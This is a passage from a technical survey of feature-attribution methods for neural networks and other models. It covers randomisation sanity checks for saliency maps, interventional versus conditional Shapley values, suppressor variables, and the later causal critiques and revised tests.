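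Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 digits, counting only non-black pixels. The correlation of absolute values now fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4 rather than zero because both maps contain the image as a factor. When they multiplied the digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors, the absolute values still correlated at 0.424 on average. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

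When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 changed from one to the other as the network's weights became random. Because of completeness, the sum of the scores also shrank towards zero along with the output. Drawing software usually hides this change by rescaling each map to the full range of brightness.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* incorporates much of this criticism. It reports the correlations with and without signs, and now criticizes integrated gradients mainly because people can't judge them by eye. Adebayo and colleagues maintain that properties such as the sum of the scores don't affect how people perceive a picture. Sundararajan and Taly, who studied one method on one dataset, agree that people look at pictures and not at the numbers, and say that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

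Researchers now largely agree that the signed scores of integrated gradients depend on the network, and that a picture of their absolute values mostly shows the input image. A test result therefore applies to the whole procedure, including any step that drops the signs or rescales the scores, so an analyst who displays the same scores differently needs a new test.

### Noise and surviving activations

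After 2018, researchers began to use the similarity scores to rank methods, with lower scores counting as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this ranking conflicts with another common test, occlusion. They tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 regions that a method scored highest in each photograph with blurred patches, one after another, and recording how fast the network's confidence in its prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly did better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three under randomisation. Better results also came from several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of the layer below according to their contributions and repeats this down to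 the pixels.

One reason for the conflict is that noise lowers the similarity. For two maps A and B, the SSIM in a window contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the covariance is not negative, this factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, which is the case for maps of random numbers. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference. The noise that Adebayo and colleagues used for calibration also scored almost exactly zero, and in a ranking by similarity, that would put it first.

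Suppose we add fresh random noise to each map from an edge detector, with nine times the variance of the edge map. Two such maps of the same image have covariance v, the variance of the edge map, while each has variance 10v. The factor above drops from 1 to about 0.1, so by this measure the edge detector now seems to respond strongly to the network. Gradients have a milder form of this problem. In deep ReLU networks, they fluctuate from pixel to pixel much as noise does, so some of their good score may come from noisiness.

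The other reason is that partway through the cascade, only the upper layers have been randomised. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, still as trained, and g is the random upper layers. If φ does not respond to some part of the image, g(φ(x)) cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights of g. A faithful attribution gives that part zero before and after the randomisation, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps of three photographs. The surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course had little relevance in all the maps.

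Large activations also tend to stay influential. After a ReLU, activations are never negative. Suppose that a unit above receives two groups of them, with every member of the first group at least K times as large as any in the second, and that its weights are independent normal variables with mean zero. The contribution of each group is then a normal variable whose variance is proportional to the sum of its squared activations. The ratio of two such variables has a Cauchy distribution. It follows that if the first group's contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's contribution exceeds it is at most

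1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

where γ² is the size of the second group divided by the size of the first. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. If the second group is nine times as large, it is about 9%. The bright regions of the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the random layers above, and many attribution methods will give those regions high scores. The theorem covers only a single unit, but the maps from VGG-16 fit it.

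Some architectures, such as ResNets, keep even more because their skip connections copy the activations of one layer past the next few layers and add them back in. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores, because much of the signal had bypassed that layer. Since the network was still doing part of what it did before, a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

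These arguments explain why a good method's maps might change only moderately during the cascade. They explain less about the last step, when no trained layer remains and φ is random too. Guided backpropagation's maps did not change there either, and the pair of X-ray maps comes from a fully random network. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test is not conclusive, since a photograph with blurred patches is unlike the images the network was trained on. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank the methods whose maps change.

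### Two revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the score. Their Smooth version deals with noise by making 50 copies of the image, adding a little random noise to each, and averaging the 50 maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also starts the randomisation at the bottom of the network, so that no trained features reach the random layers.

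On ImageNet photographs, this averaging raised the similarity most for gradient-based methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as Binder's argument predicts. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for a ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a little of the difference between methods.

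The Efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The entropy is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative increase in entropy, (ξ′ − ξ)/ξ, from the trained network's map to the map of a fully random network. The researchers reason that a random network contains less information, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. A method that returns pure noise has about the same entropy for both networks and gets a result near zero, whereas the original test would give it top marks.

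They applied this version to ten methods and a random attribution on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and above SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. This reverses the order Adebayo and colleagues reported. No method ranked best in every case. The random attribution ranked lower than under the original test, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP sometimes ranked below it by small margins.

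Entropy also fails to detect changes in position, because it is computed from a histogram of the scores, which doesn't record where they are. Suppose a trained network's map highlights a dog, and the random network's map gives the same scores to the pixels of a sofa instead. The two maps have the same entropy, so the measured change is zero.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well its results withstood small disturbances to the inputs or weights and reacted to large ones. Across 16 combinations of task and set of methods, one of the two new versions scored highest every time, though once by only 0.001. The highest score was 0.74. The maps from all ten methods changed to some extent under randomisation, and the researchers conclude that all of the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass if the only requirement is that the map responds to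 the weights.

### What follows from a pass or a failure

Passing the test rules out that the map would have been the same without training, but it does not show that the map describes the network correctly. The edge detector with added noise would pass, and so would a method that used the weights only to scramble the pixels. A low similarity between the maps of the trained and random networks also means less if two equally accurate networks, trained from different seeds, give maps that differ just as much.

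If a map looks the same for a trained network and a fully random one, nobody can use it to tell the two apart, whatever the reason for the similarity. That disqualifies the map for debugging, at least in the form displayed. A high similarity score partway through the cascade is much weaker evidence against a method, because it may come from the trained layers below, skip connections, black pixels or discarded signs. Yona and Greenfeld add that the training task can also produce it. Neither result shows that the method ignores the network in general.

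The 2018 verdicts on particular methods have not held up well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, but noted that the behaviour it measured depends on how the experimenter draws those weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which studied networks that locate objects in images, found that a version of guided backpropagation failed on one of the networks it compared.

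The basic requirement, that attributions change when the network is randomised, has lasted better, partly because it is easy to check. A 2023 textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls it a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Designers of new methods soon adopted it as a target. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies LRP and gradient × input so that the outline of the bird or digit largely disappears under randomisation. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that methods that learn which parts of an image to cover also pass. Since Binder's result, designers who aim for the lowest similarity have to show that the improvement does not come from noise.

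The original procedure is also still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascade to a newer kind of image network and reports the correlation of absolute values, the measure that Sundararajan and Taly criticised in 2018. Other researchers use the random network as a control for other kinds of explanation, including probes (small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations) and circuits (the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task).

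## 2019–2020: changing a model's inputs or conditioning on its data

Randomisation tests change the network and keep the reference distribution P fixed. Shapley values also depend on how an analyst uses P to fill in absent features, which researchers disagreed about in 2019 and 2020. Some wanted to set the known features and draw the absent ones from P regardless of the known values, while others wanted to fill in only values that occur together with the known features in the data.

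With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly these features come before i in a random order. The value function v(S), the model's output with only the features in S present, has two common definitions:

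interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

x is the input to explain, X is a random row from P, and R contains the features outside S. The interventional value function sets the features in S to their values in x and averages the model's output while the features in R keep their usual distribution. The conditional value function averages the output only over rows that match x on S. The two are the same if the features are independent. In both cases, v(∅) is the model's average output and the value of the full set is f(x), so the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. The definitions differ only in how they divide this sum among the features.

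Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal variables with correlation 0.5, the model is f = x₁, and the input is (2, 2). Among rows with x₂ = 2, the average of x₁ is 0.5 · 2 = 1.

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

With two features, each of the two orders has probability 1/2. The interventional score of x₂ is ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0, which leaves 2 for x₁. The conditional score of x₂ is ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.5, which leaves 1.5 for x₁. The model ignores x₂, but x₂ still gets a nonzero conditional score because knowing its value helps predict the output.

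### Inputs as causes of the output

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined it with the conditional value function. Because this function is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should be defined with the interventional function. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

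Their argument distinguishes a feature of a real object from the value entered into the algorithm. A patient's blood pressure normally matches the value in a program's blood pressure field, but anyone can type in a different number. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from each real feature to its input and from each input to the output. The real features may cause each other or share causes in any way.

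Setting the inputs in S by hand deletes the arrows into them from the real features. The other inputs still come from real objects, so they keep their natural joint distribution, including the correlations among themselves. Therefore

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

This is the interventional value function. The back-door criterion gives the same result, because every back-door path from the inputs in S to the output passes through the other inputs. The derivation's only causal assumption is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. Janzing and colleagues note that Datta, Sen and Zick published the main ideas in a more general form in 2016.

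To illustrate the problem with conditioning, they use two binary features that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. For the model f = x₁, the conditional score of x₂ is x₁/2 − 1/4, so it is always 1/4 or −1/4 even though the model does not use x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) raise the same objection in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They propose that an attribution method should satisfy an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not use. Shapley's original theory contains a similar axiom, but it applies to v, and the conditional v can depend on a feature even when f does not.

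In one experiment, a linear model was trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements taken from each of 442 patients. The fitting procedure set seven coefficients to zero, yet the unused features received nonzero conditional scores. An auditor who had forbidden one of these features could wrongly conclude from its score that the model uses it.

A conditional score can also move in the wrong direction. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y and a dataset with three equally common rows (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score of y is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising y increases the prediction but lowers y's score, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which predicts a high output.

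Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models. They took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, as the correct score. Interventional scores came closer to this than conditional ones, both on simulated normal data and on measurements from smartphone sensors. However, this formula is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model, so the simulations can't show which definition is right, and the argument about inputs and real features has to be judged without them.

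### The case for conditioning

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) took the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They regarded SHAP's independence assumption as a source of error and developed better estimates of the conditional distribution.

The main argument for conditioning is that a model should not be evaluated at implausible points. A medical model's inputs might include waist circumference and body mass index. To compute an interventional score, the analyst combines one patient's waist circumference with other patients' body mass indices, and some of these combinations do not occur in any person. If the correlation in the example above is 0.99, rows with x₂ = 2 have values of x₁ centred on 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The interventional formula pairs x₂ = 2 with values of x₁ centred on 0, which is 14 standard deviations away. This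 does no harm for f = x₁, because we know the formula for all inputs. But a neural network has not been trained on such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary, and they are weighted the same in the scores as its outputs for realistic rows.

Conditioning avoids these points, but the analyst then has to estimate how the features depend on each other. The simplest estimate of v(S) is the average output over the training rows that match x exactly on S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this estimate fails when every value in x occurs only once in the data. This often happens with continuous measurements, and adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset is enough to cause it. For any nonempty S, the only matching row is then x itself, so v(S) = f(x). The first feature in each order gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. In the example with f =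 x₁, the result would be about (1, 1) whatever the correlation.

They also tried counting a row as a match if each of its features was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the value in x. The scores changed with the cutoff, and they found no clear way to choose it. Aas and colleagues offer other options, such as assuming that the features are jointly normal or giving more weight to training rows near x. These can lead to different scores for the same model and input, so a conditional attribution also depends on how the analyst models the data.

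### Loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend interventional scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the process that produced the data. They argue that neither definition is right in general, and support this with one example of each use.

In the first example, a bank rejects a loan application and the applicant wants to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then worked down each ranking, setting as many as ten features to their means one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking gave credit to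 features that were merely correlated with those the model used most, and changing them has little or no effect on the prediction.

This test favours the interventional ranking by design. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, setting feature i to its mean changes the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's interventional score. The test also changes the values entered for an applicant, which is different from changing the applicant's circumstances. Someone who pays off a debt may change several columns at once, and applicants can't change their age to the average. To address the second problem, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a reference row that has the same values for everything the applicant can't change. Those features then get a score of zero.

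The second example is about biological discovery. Chen and colleagues took measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. When they ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 true genes than the interventional one at each position in the list. A score for a gene the model doesn't use can be useful here, because the Lasso may have dropped a true gene and kept a correlated one.

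They then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which also penalises squared weights and therefore spreads weight over correlated genes. Using interventional scores, they found more true genes with the Elastic Net than with the Lasso, and they judged this change of model about as effective as using conditional scores for the Lasso. Estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

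A third dataset shows how conditional scores depend on which columns are included in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. It had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, and including it in the explanation reduced the conditional scores of the other features, although the model and the people were the same. The researchers say this could help detect bias, since a model may depend on an excluded sensitive feature through correlated ones. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find those correlated features.

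### Models that agree on the data

When features are strongly correlated, choosing between the definitions becomes an identification problem. The table gives the scores at (2, 2) for three models of two standard normal features.

| Model | Interventional, any correlation | Conditional, correlation 0.5 | Conditional, correlation near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| x₂ | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
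| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

For f = x₁ and a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores are (2 − ρ, ρ), which tend to (1, 1) as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 the three models make the same prediction for every row that can occur. The conditional value function uses f only at such rows, so it must give all three the same scores, however much data is available. If x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors that always agree, an engineer can't tell from conditional scores which one the model relies on, and this matters as soon as one of them breaks.

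Interventional scores do separate the three models, because they depend on outputs for inputs such as (0, 2). Nobody can observe such a row, but anyone can feed it to the program. The training data, however, place no constraint on the output there. Every model of the form

f = (1 − c)x₁ + c x₂

fits the data equally well when the features are equal, and its interventional scores at (2, 2) are (2 − 2c, 2c). With c = −5 they are (12, −10), although the model's prediction is still 2.

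The training procedure determines c. Gradient descent on these data changes both weights by the same amount at every step because the two features are equal in every row. Any difference between the starting weights, which the random seed sets, therefore remains after training. A penalty on squared weights would instead lead to c = 1/2. The interventional scores correctly describe the resulting function, but a researcher who reads them as facts about the data may be mistaking an effect of the random seed for a property of the data.

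Interventional scores thus require outputs that the training data did not determine, and conditional scores can't distinguish models that agree on the data. With a correlation of 0.99, the models are distinguishable in principle, but only by the small differences between x₁ and x₂, which noise in the target can easily hide.

### A suppressor at a single input

Conditional scores are "true to the data" in the sense that they use the correlations between features, but they do not necessarily show which features carry information about the target. In the earlier example of a brain signal Y and a disturbance N, the two channels are x₁ = Y + N and x₂ = N, and the best model is f = x₁ − x₂.

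When Y = 1 and N = −1, the input is (0, −1) and the model correctly predicts 1. All the means are zero, so each input's interventional score is its weight times its value, which gives 1 · 0 = 0 for x₁ and −1 · (−1) = 1 for x₂. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, the channel that contains no signal. x₁ scores zero because it is at its average value, not because the model ignores it.

For the conditional scores, v({1}) is the expected signal given x₁ = 0, which is x₁/2 = 0. The disturbance is independent of the signal, so v({2}) is also 0. With both channels present, the value is 1. Each channel therefore gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. The suppressor gets as much credit as the channel with the signal because x₂ is highly informative about Y once x₁ is known.

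In general, the conditional score of x₂ in this example is (Y − N)/4. Either definition would give a wrong answer to a user trying to locate the signal.

### Tracing information through the inputs

A feature can matter to a prediction because the model uses it or because it carries information that the model gets from another feature. Some methods measure both kinds of importance and try to relate them. They mostly measure importance over a whole dataset, as the change in the model's average error, rather than for a single prediction.

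"Relative Feature Importance," by König, Molnar and colleagues, introduced a method of the same name that extends permutation importance. The analyst chooses a set G of other variables and replaces the feature with random draws that preserve its relationship to G, rather than shuffling it freely. The resulting increase in error is the part of the feature's importance that G cannot account for.

For example, suppose the target equals x₁, the model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8. Shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. Replacing it with random draws given x₂ raises the error only to 2(1 − 0.8²) = 0.72. So 0.72 is the importance of x₁ relative to x₂, and the information in x₂ can account for the other 1.28.

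König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) build on this idea in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*. Like Janzing and colleagues, they distinguish a variable in the world from the corresponding input of the model. Direct importance measures how much the predictions improve when an analyst restores one input after replacing it with noise. Associative importance measures how much they improve when the analyst uses one variable to reconstruct all the inputs related to it. In a model that predicts from postcode and job experience, ethnicity has no direct importance, but it can have associative importance if it is related to postcode.

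DEDACT divides each kind of importance into parts. It divides an input's direct importance by source, measuring how much of that importance an analyst can recover by reconstructing the input from another variable. In the example above, the part of x₁'s direct importance that comes from x₂ is 1.28. DEDACT divides a variable's associative importance by the inputs it passes through. To find how much of ethnicity's importance passes through the postcode, the analyst uses ethnicity to reconstruct only the postcode input and leaves job experience as noise.

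One test of DEDACT uses simulated data about prostate cancer. The labels are partly wrong because doctors relied on PSA, a blood marker. To avoid this bias, an engineer leaves PSA out of the model and uses only another biomarker and how much the patient cycles. Cycling raises PSA, so the model learns to use it as a substitute. DEDACT shows that PSA influences the model through the cycling input, and that PSA could account for all of cycling's direct importance. The engineer needs both kinds of importance to identify which input to remove.

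The method does not require a causal graph, but an analyst must be able to sample from the conditional distributions. König and colleagues tested it only on linear simulations with normal noise, where such sampling is easy. They also warn that reconstructing one input separately from the others can produce unrealistic combinations, so the method can still evaluate the model on inputs unlike the data.

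### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep suppressors from getting credit. Their main example concerns a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrates eaten C, on diabetes Y (1 if present, 0 if not) and on noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

Diabetes has a probability of 15% and is unrelated to the size of the breakfast, C. If glucose, G, is 130 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the probability of diabetes is about 99% when C = 20 and below 0.1% when C = 100, because a large breakfast can explain the high glucose without diabetes. Conditional Shapley values therefore give high values of C a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

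Glucose is a collider here, and conditioning on it connects C with Y. Martin and Haufe call the features in S the context and propose to intervene on them instead of observing them. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context S is then

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and cc-Shapley averages this over all contexts with the usual weights. Setting glucose by hand removes the arrows into it, so C tells us nothing about Y and its score is zero. Glucose keeps its score, including the part that comes from knowing C. The researchers prove that a feature gets a score of zero whenever the causal graph has no open path between it and the target.

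In the two-channel example, the cc-Shapley scores at (0, −1) are (0.5, 0). The suppressor now scores zero, but the scores no longer add up to the prediction of 1. The definition treats Xⱼ differently from the features in its context, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley scores generally do not add up this way.

One comparison of the definitions used 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. Conditioning on a second feature often changed the first feature's coefficient considerably when the second was mainly a collider, whereas intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. On real measurements of eight proteins, conditional Shapley values gave mixed or negative scores to one protein that was weakly positively associated with the target, while cc-Shapley gave it slightly positive scores. The correct scores for these data are unknown, and agreement with the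 simple association is only weak evidence that a score is right, since a feature's role can depend on other features.

The method requires the causal graph of the data, which usually takes expert knowledge to construct, and it assumes that no common cause is missing from the graph. It also requires fitting two models for every feature and context, and the number of contexts doubles with each added feature.

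A more basic limit is that the formula contains Y but not f, so it describes how features relate to the target, and an engineer can't use it to learn what a particular model does. Martin and Haufe also computed a 2020 variant by Heskes and colleagues that uses the model and intervenes on real features. It gave carbohydrates a negative score, which Martin and Haufe call false. The score is false as a statement about diabetes, but it is informative for someone checking the model, because the fitted model lowers its prediction when C rises and G stays the same.

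### Conditions under which the meanings of "irrelevant" agree

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, compare definitions of importance by asking when each one counts a feature as irrelevant. For a feature Xⱼ and a target Y, the main definitions are these:

| Kind of irrelevance | Xⱼ is irrelevant if … |
|---|---|
| Functional | the output of f never depends on Xⱼ |
| Conditional statistical | Y is independent of Xⱼ given all the other features |
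| Risk-based | the best model without Xⱼ predicts as well as the best model with it |
| Marginal statistical | Y is independent of Xⱼ |
| Causal | setting Xⱼ to different values leaves the distribution of Y unchanged |

Functional and conditional statistical irrelevance provably agree if the target equals f(X) exactly, f is sufficiently smooth, and Xⱼ still varies over a continuous range when the other features are fixed. Conditional statistical and risk-based irrelevance also provably agree if the class of models is rich enough to contain the true distribution of Y given the features, and if the loss rewards predicting that whole distribution. Squared error does not meet the last condition, because it rewards only a correct mean.

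Marginal statistical and causal irrelevance agree if Xⱼ is as good as randomly assigned and every value of interest can occur. If Xⱼ is independent of the other features, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but the reverse can fail, as it does for the two coins in the earlier section.

The suppressor x₂ meets the conditions within each group. The target equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, and x₂ still varies when x₁ is fixed. x₂ is also independent of the brain signal and does not affect it. It is therefore relevant under the functional, conditional and risk-based definitions but irrelevant under the marginal and causal ones. The dispute about suppressors follows this same division between definitions.

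Shapley values fit only partly into the scheme. Raskutti and colleagues show that a feature with no effect in any context gets a score of zero, but a feature that does have an effect can also score zero if its positive and negative contributions cancel.

One of their counterexamples has two features that are always equal, X₁ = X₂, and the target ½X₁ + ½X₂. Neither feature adds information about the target once the other is known, so both are irrelevant in the conditional statistical sense, although removing both would leave nothing to predict from. The function f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ uses both features; for example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. The input (2, 0) never occurs in the data, so a network could fit the data perfectly and return any other number for that input. If training had produced f = x₂ instead, every prediction on the data would be the same, but x₁ would be functionally irrelevant.

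## 2021: whether the training task distorts the comparison

The networks in the 2018 randomisation tests had learned to recognise digits, clothes or the main object in a photograph. In 2021, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Yona and Greenfeld argued that this choice of tasks may have determined some of the results. They focused mainly on guided backpropagation, which had failed the tests while the plain gradient passed.

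An MNIST image shows a single digit on a black background, so a network trained to name the digit has to respond to it. A network with random weights may also respond mostly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else and convolutional networks extract useful features even without training. A method that describes both networks correctly could highlight the digit in both maps, so their similarity would not be evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld call MNIST an extreme case, but they suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and in the centre of the picture.

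This argument assumes that a correct map highlights the digit. But a digit recogniser may well depend on black pixels too, since closing the two gaps of a 3 turns it into an 8. Yona and Greenfeld put "correct" in quotation marks, and note that researchers know the right map only for tasks designed to have one. The task also can't fully explain the result, because gradient maps of the same digits did change. Either the method matters too, or gradient maps passed the test for a poor reason, such as the noise that Binder and colleagues describe.

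### The causal effect of model choice

Yona and Greenfeld state the question with a causal graph of four variables. T is the task, X the image, S the saliency map and M the choice of model, where M = 1 stands for the trained network M_t and M = 0 for a random network M′ with the same architecture. Arrows run from T to M and X, and from both of these to S. For an image x, the causal effect of model choice is

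Λ(x) = E[S | X = x, do(M = 1)] − E[S | X = x, do(M = 0)]

where E averages over any randomness in the attribution method. Λ(x) has one value per pixel. For a method that ignores the network, such as an edge detector, all these values are zero.

Yona and Greenfeld then point to the back-door path M ← T → X → S. They conclude that the task confounds M and S, and that one has to condition on T to get rid of the do(·) terms. For a deterministic method, this gives

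Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

For each task, the sum includes the difference between the map of the network trained on that task and the map of the random network, weighted by the probability that the image x came from that task. In their view, the 2018 tests evaluated this sum only for "natural" tasks, where the differences may be unusually small.

Their first example gives equal prior probability to two tasks, ordinary digit recognition and the detection of deleted bottom halves (the half-digit task). They need both weights to be positive and do not calculate them, but Bayes' rule gives the values. If an intact digit x has probability p under the standard task, it has probability p/2 under the half-digit task, because only half of the digits there stay intact. Therefore

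Pr(half-digit task | x) = (p/2) / (p + p/2) = 1/3

and the standard task has a weight of 2/3. If the maps of the trained and the random network differ by zero on the standard task and by d on the half-digit task, then Λ(x) = (2/3) · 0 + (1/3) · d = d/3. A digit without its bottom half can't come from the standard task, so for that image Λ(x) is the full difference on the half-digit task.

### Fixing the image already blocks the path

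The formula gives a correct average, but it isn't needed to correct for confounding. Holding the image X fixed already blocks the path M ← T → X → S, because X is the middle variable of the chain T → X → S. Λ(x) holds the image fixed by definition, and Adebayo and colleagues did so by computing both maps from the same photograph. The task would confound the comparison only if the images also differed, as they did for the published X-ray and street-scene networks.

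If M has just two values, the graph also cannot give each task its own trained map S(x; M_t), as the formula does. The only arrows into S come from X and M, so a deterministic method can produce only two maps of a given image.

There are two ways to repair this. M could stand for the network itself, with a separate value for every set of weights, in which case fixing X blocks the only back-door path. Or M could keep its two values and the graph could include another arrow, T → S, because the task determines which network "trained" refers to. This creates a second path, M ← T → S, but that path could cause confounding only if the task influenced whether a researcher looks at the trained or the random network. It doesn't here, because the researcher computes both maps for every task.

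The treatment is still ambiguous. Replacing a random network with a trained one means using a digit recogniser in one task and a detector of missing halves in the other. These are different treatments, and they can have different effects on the map of the same image. Statisticians call a variable like T, on which the size of an effect depends, an effect modifier.

Let δ_t(x) be the difference S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) for one task. A method that is insensitive to the network in general has δ_t(x) = 0 for every task and every image. A zero on MNIST can't establish this, because the difference may not be zero on other tasks. A clear difference on one task is enough to refute it, so a single convincing example can rebut a general verdict on guided backpropagation without a graph or weights.

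Averaging over tasks can hide an effect, because positive and negative differences can cancel. Suppose a pixel scores 0.5 in the random network's map, 0.4 in the digit recogniser's and 0.7 in the half-digit network's. The differences from the random network are −0.1 and 0.2. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 they average to zero, although both trained networks' scores differ from the random network's. Averaging the absolute differences would prevent this.

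The result also depends on how the researcher distributes probability over tasks. If the half-digit task has prior probability π and deletes the bottom half of a digit with probability q, its weight for an intact digit is π(1 − q)/(1 − πq). If, as before, there is no difference on the standard task, Λ(x) is this weight times d.

| Prior probability π of the half-digit task | Deletion probability q | Λ(x) for an intact digit |
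|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 d |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 d |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 d |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 d |

The first three rows describe the same networks and maps. Digits don't come from a natural population of tasks, so nobody can say which row is right. The size of Λ(x) is therefore hard to interpret, though the separate differences δ_t(x) have a clear meaning.

### Half digits, shapes and pairs of photographs

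For the half-digit example, Yona and Greenfeld trained a convolutional network to detect the deletion with perfect accuracy. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps look clearly different from those of a random network. They did not measure the difference on the standard task but inferred from the 2018 results that it was about zero.

The claim that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps never change rests partly on a programming error, at least for photographs. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) obtained different guided backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the maps of both methods identical when early layers were randomized. They mention the bug in connection with Inception v3's maps of photographs, so it is unclear whether it also affected the digits.

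In the second experiment, every image contained an MNIST digit, either alone or with a random rectangle or an empty circle. Yona and Greenfeld trained one network to recognise which addition, if any, was present and another to recognise the digit. Both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. In the examples they show, the maps from both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlight the object that determines the label and look different from the random network's maps.

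This design is better than the first because both tasks use the same images, so any image can come from either task. A researcher can also compare the two trained networks directly, without the random network. Both trained networks are equally accurate, so a difference between their maps reflects what each has learned, apart from variation due to the random seed.

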